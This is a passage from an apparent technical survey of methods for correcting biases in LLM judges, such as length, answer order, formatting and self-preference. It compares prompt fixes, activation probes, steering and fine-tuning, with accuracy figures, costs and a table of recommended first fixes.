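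The probe and the prompt are given the same 256 labels, but the probe learns from all of them, while the prompt is a fixed instruction that apparently uses none. On LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where length predicts most of the human labels, the probe can gain a lot by learning whether longer or shorter answers tend to win, which a prompt that says to ignore length can't do. A fairer test would use the labels to choose among several prompts, or include some of them in the prompt as worked examples. It would also run the calibrated prompt with the answers in both orders, which would take two calls, the same as the probe.

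Fine-tuning the judge on the labels improved accuracy more than the probe did. In a smaller comparison with 256 labels, four judges averaged 55.0% accuracy with the plain verdict, 63.4% with the probe and 72.4% after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. On safety questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, the probe lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 59.2%, while LoRA raised it to 75.3%.

Full fine-tuning did worse than a probe trained on the same labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained every weight of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge on 3,349 labels and tested it on 590 pairs. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%, while the probe reached 75.3%. Most of the loss was on safety pairs. They used a standard training recipe without tuning it, so the result is weak evidence of what careful fine-tuning could do, and they don't claim otherwise.

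### A better verdict from a biased judge

The probe in these tests computes a separate verdict from the judge's activations and leaves the judge as biased as before, so it isn't an internal edit. When Mukherjee and Sitaram did edit the judge, by removing the length subspace, its preference for length changed but its agreement with humans did not. A method can therefore read out a better verdict without removing a bias, and vice versa.

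A probe can introduce a new bias. Suppose a judge favours long answers and a developer trains a probe on a benchmark where the shorter answer is usually right. The probe may learn to favour short answers. Its accuracy on that benchmark will rise, but it could do worse than the original judge on questions that need a full answer.

This matters if the verdicts become training data. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained small models on preferences labelled by a judge, by a probe or by humans. On LLMBar, a model trained on the judge's labels matched human preferences on 46.3% of 80 test pairs. A model trained on the probe's labels reached 78.7%, close to the 82.5% reached with human labels. But always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on the benchmark's adversarial part, so the model may have learned little more than to prefer shorter answers. On RewardBench 2, using the probe's labels improved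 the score by only 1 to 3 points.

### Access and cost

Outside developers can't use probes or edits on closed judges. The table lists what each approach needs beyond the matched pairs used to measure the bias.

| Approach | Access to the judge | Extra data | Calls per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, rubric or requested reasoning | Prompt only | None, or some labels for tuning | 1 |
| Order swap | Prompt only | None | 2 |
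| Self-critique or PBP | Prompt only | None | 2 or more |
| Expected rating | Token probabilities | None | 1 |
| Probe | Activations | Labels from the same kind of task | 2 |
| Steering or projection | Activations, with the ability to change them | Matched pairs for each cue and judge | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a provider's training service | Labels | 1 or 2 |

Storage is rarely an obstacle for internal methods. The probe for the Mistral judge has 41 parameters and takes up 164 bytes, compared with 94 gigabytes for the fully fine-tuned copy. Fitting and checking these methods again for each judge is more of a burden. Mukherjee and Sitaram note that each judge encodes a bias in its own coordinates. A warning in the prompt needs no conversion from one judge to another, although its effect also varies between judges.

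Prompt-based fixes make each run of the judge cost more, because longer reasoning uses more tokens and judging the answers in a second order doubles the calls. The total can still be low. Soumik estimates that an evaluation with the combined strategies costs about $0.001 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 on Claude Sonnet 4.

The expected rating, which averages over the judge's possible verdicts, is a useful middle option between prompts and internal methods. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that this averaging beat taking the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B scored single answers on RewardBench, its accuracy was 69.6% when it was asked for reasoning and its printed score was used, and 79.3% when it gave no reasoning and the expected rating was used.

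Reasoning hurt accuracy here because the judge commits to one line of argument, which concentrates its probability on fewer scores and hides slight preferences. It still helped small models pick the better of two answers. Without reasoning, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, even with averaging. These tests measure accuracy, not bias, and an average over a biased distribution is still biased.

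### What to try first

The simplest fix is often to remove the cue from the input, because a judge can't respond to a cue that isn't in its input. If the cue can't be removed, the next option for a prompted judge is to change the prompt. Internal edits make most sense for single-number reward models, which take no instructions, and for open-weight judges that remain biased after a developer has tuned the prompt.

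| Bias | Try first | Evidence for it | Internal alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer order | Judge both orders and allow ties. If one answer is clearly better, request reasoning instead | Good for consistency (Zarei and colleagues), mixed for accuracy (Soumik) | Removing attention heads shrinks the average gap, with no reported accuracy |
| Length | Give all answers the same length limit, or use self-critique | The longer summary's win rate fell from 74% to 57% under a limit (Zarei and colleagues). Self-critique raised accuracy in three judges (Yin and colleagues) | Projection in reward models, after checking whether they reward or penalise length |
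| Formatting | Convert all answers to plain text, or use self-critique | Conversion removes the cue, but its effect on accuracy is untested. Self-critique gained 1 to 4 points (Yin and colleagues) | Switching off markdown features in reward models, not yet compared with plain text |
| Attached labels | Delete them | The judge no longer sees the cue | Steering moved scores back towards their original level, as a test of causation and not a proposed fix (Xu and colleagues) |
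| Fabricated authority | Warn the judge | Gains of 12 to 24 points in three judges, with the cue only on wrong answers (Yin and colleagues) | No edit tested against a warning |
| Confident wording | Warn the judge or use self-critique. Try PBP for near-equal answers | Gains of 3 to 4 points in two judges (Yin and colleagues). PBP nearly removed the shift, with many ties (Tapwal and colleagues) | Removing the hedging direction in reward models |
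| Agreement with the user | Hide the user's opinion if the task doesn't depend on it | The judge no longer sees the cue, but no study here tests this on prompted judges | Projection in reward models also reduced agreement with users who were right |
| Self-preference | Use a judge from another model family | The judge has no answer of its own to favour, though shared errors can remain | Steering also reversed justified choices |
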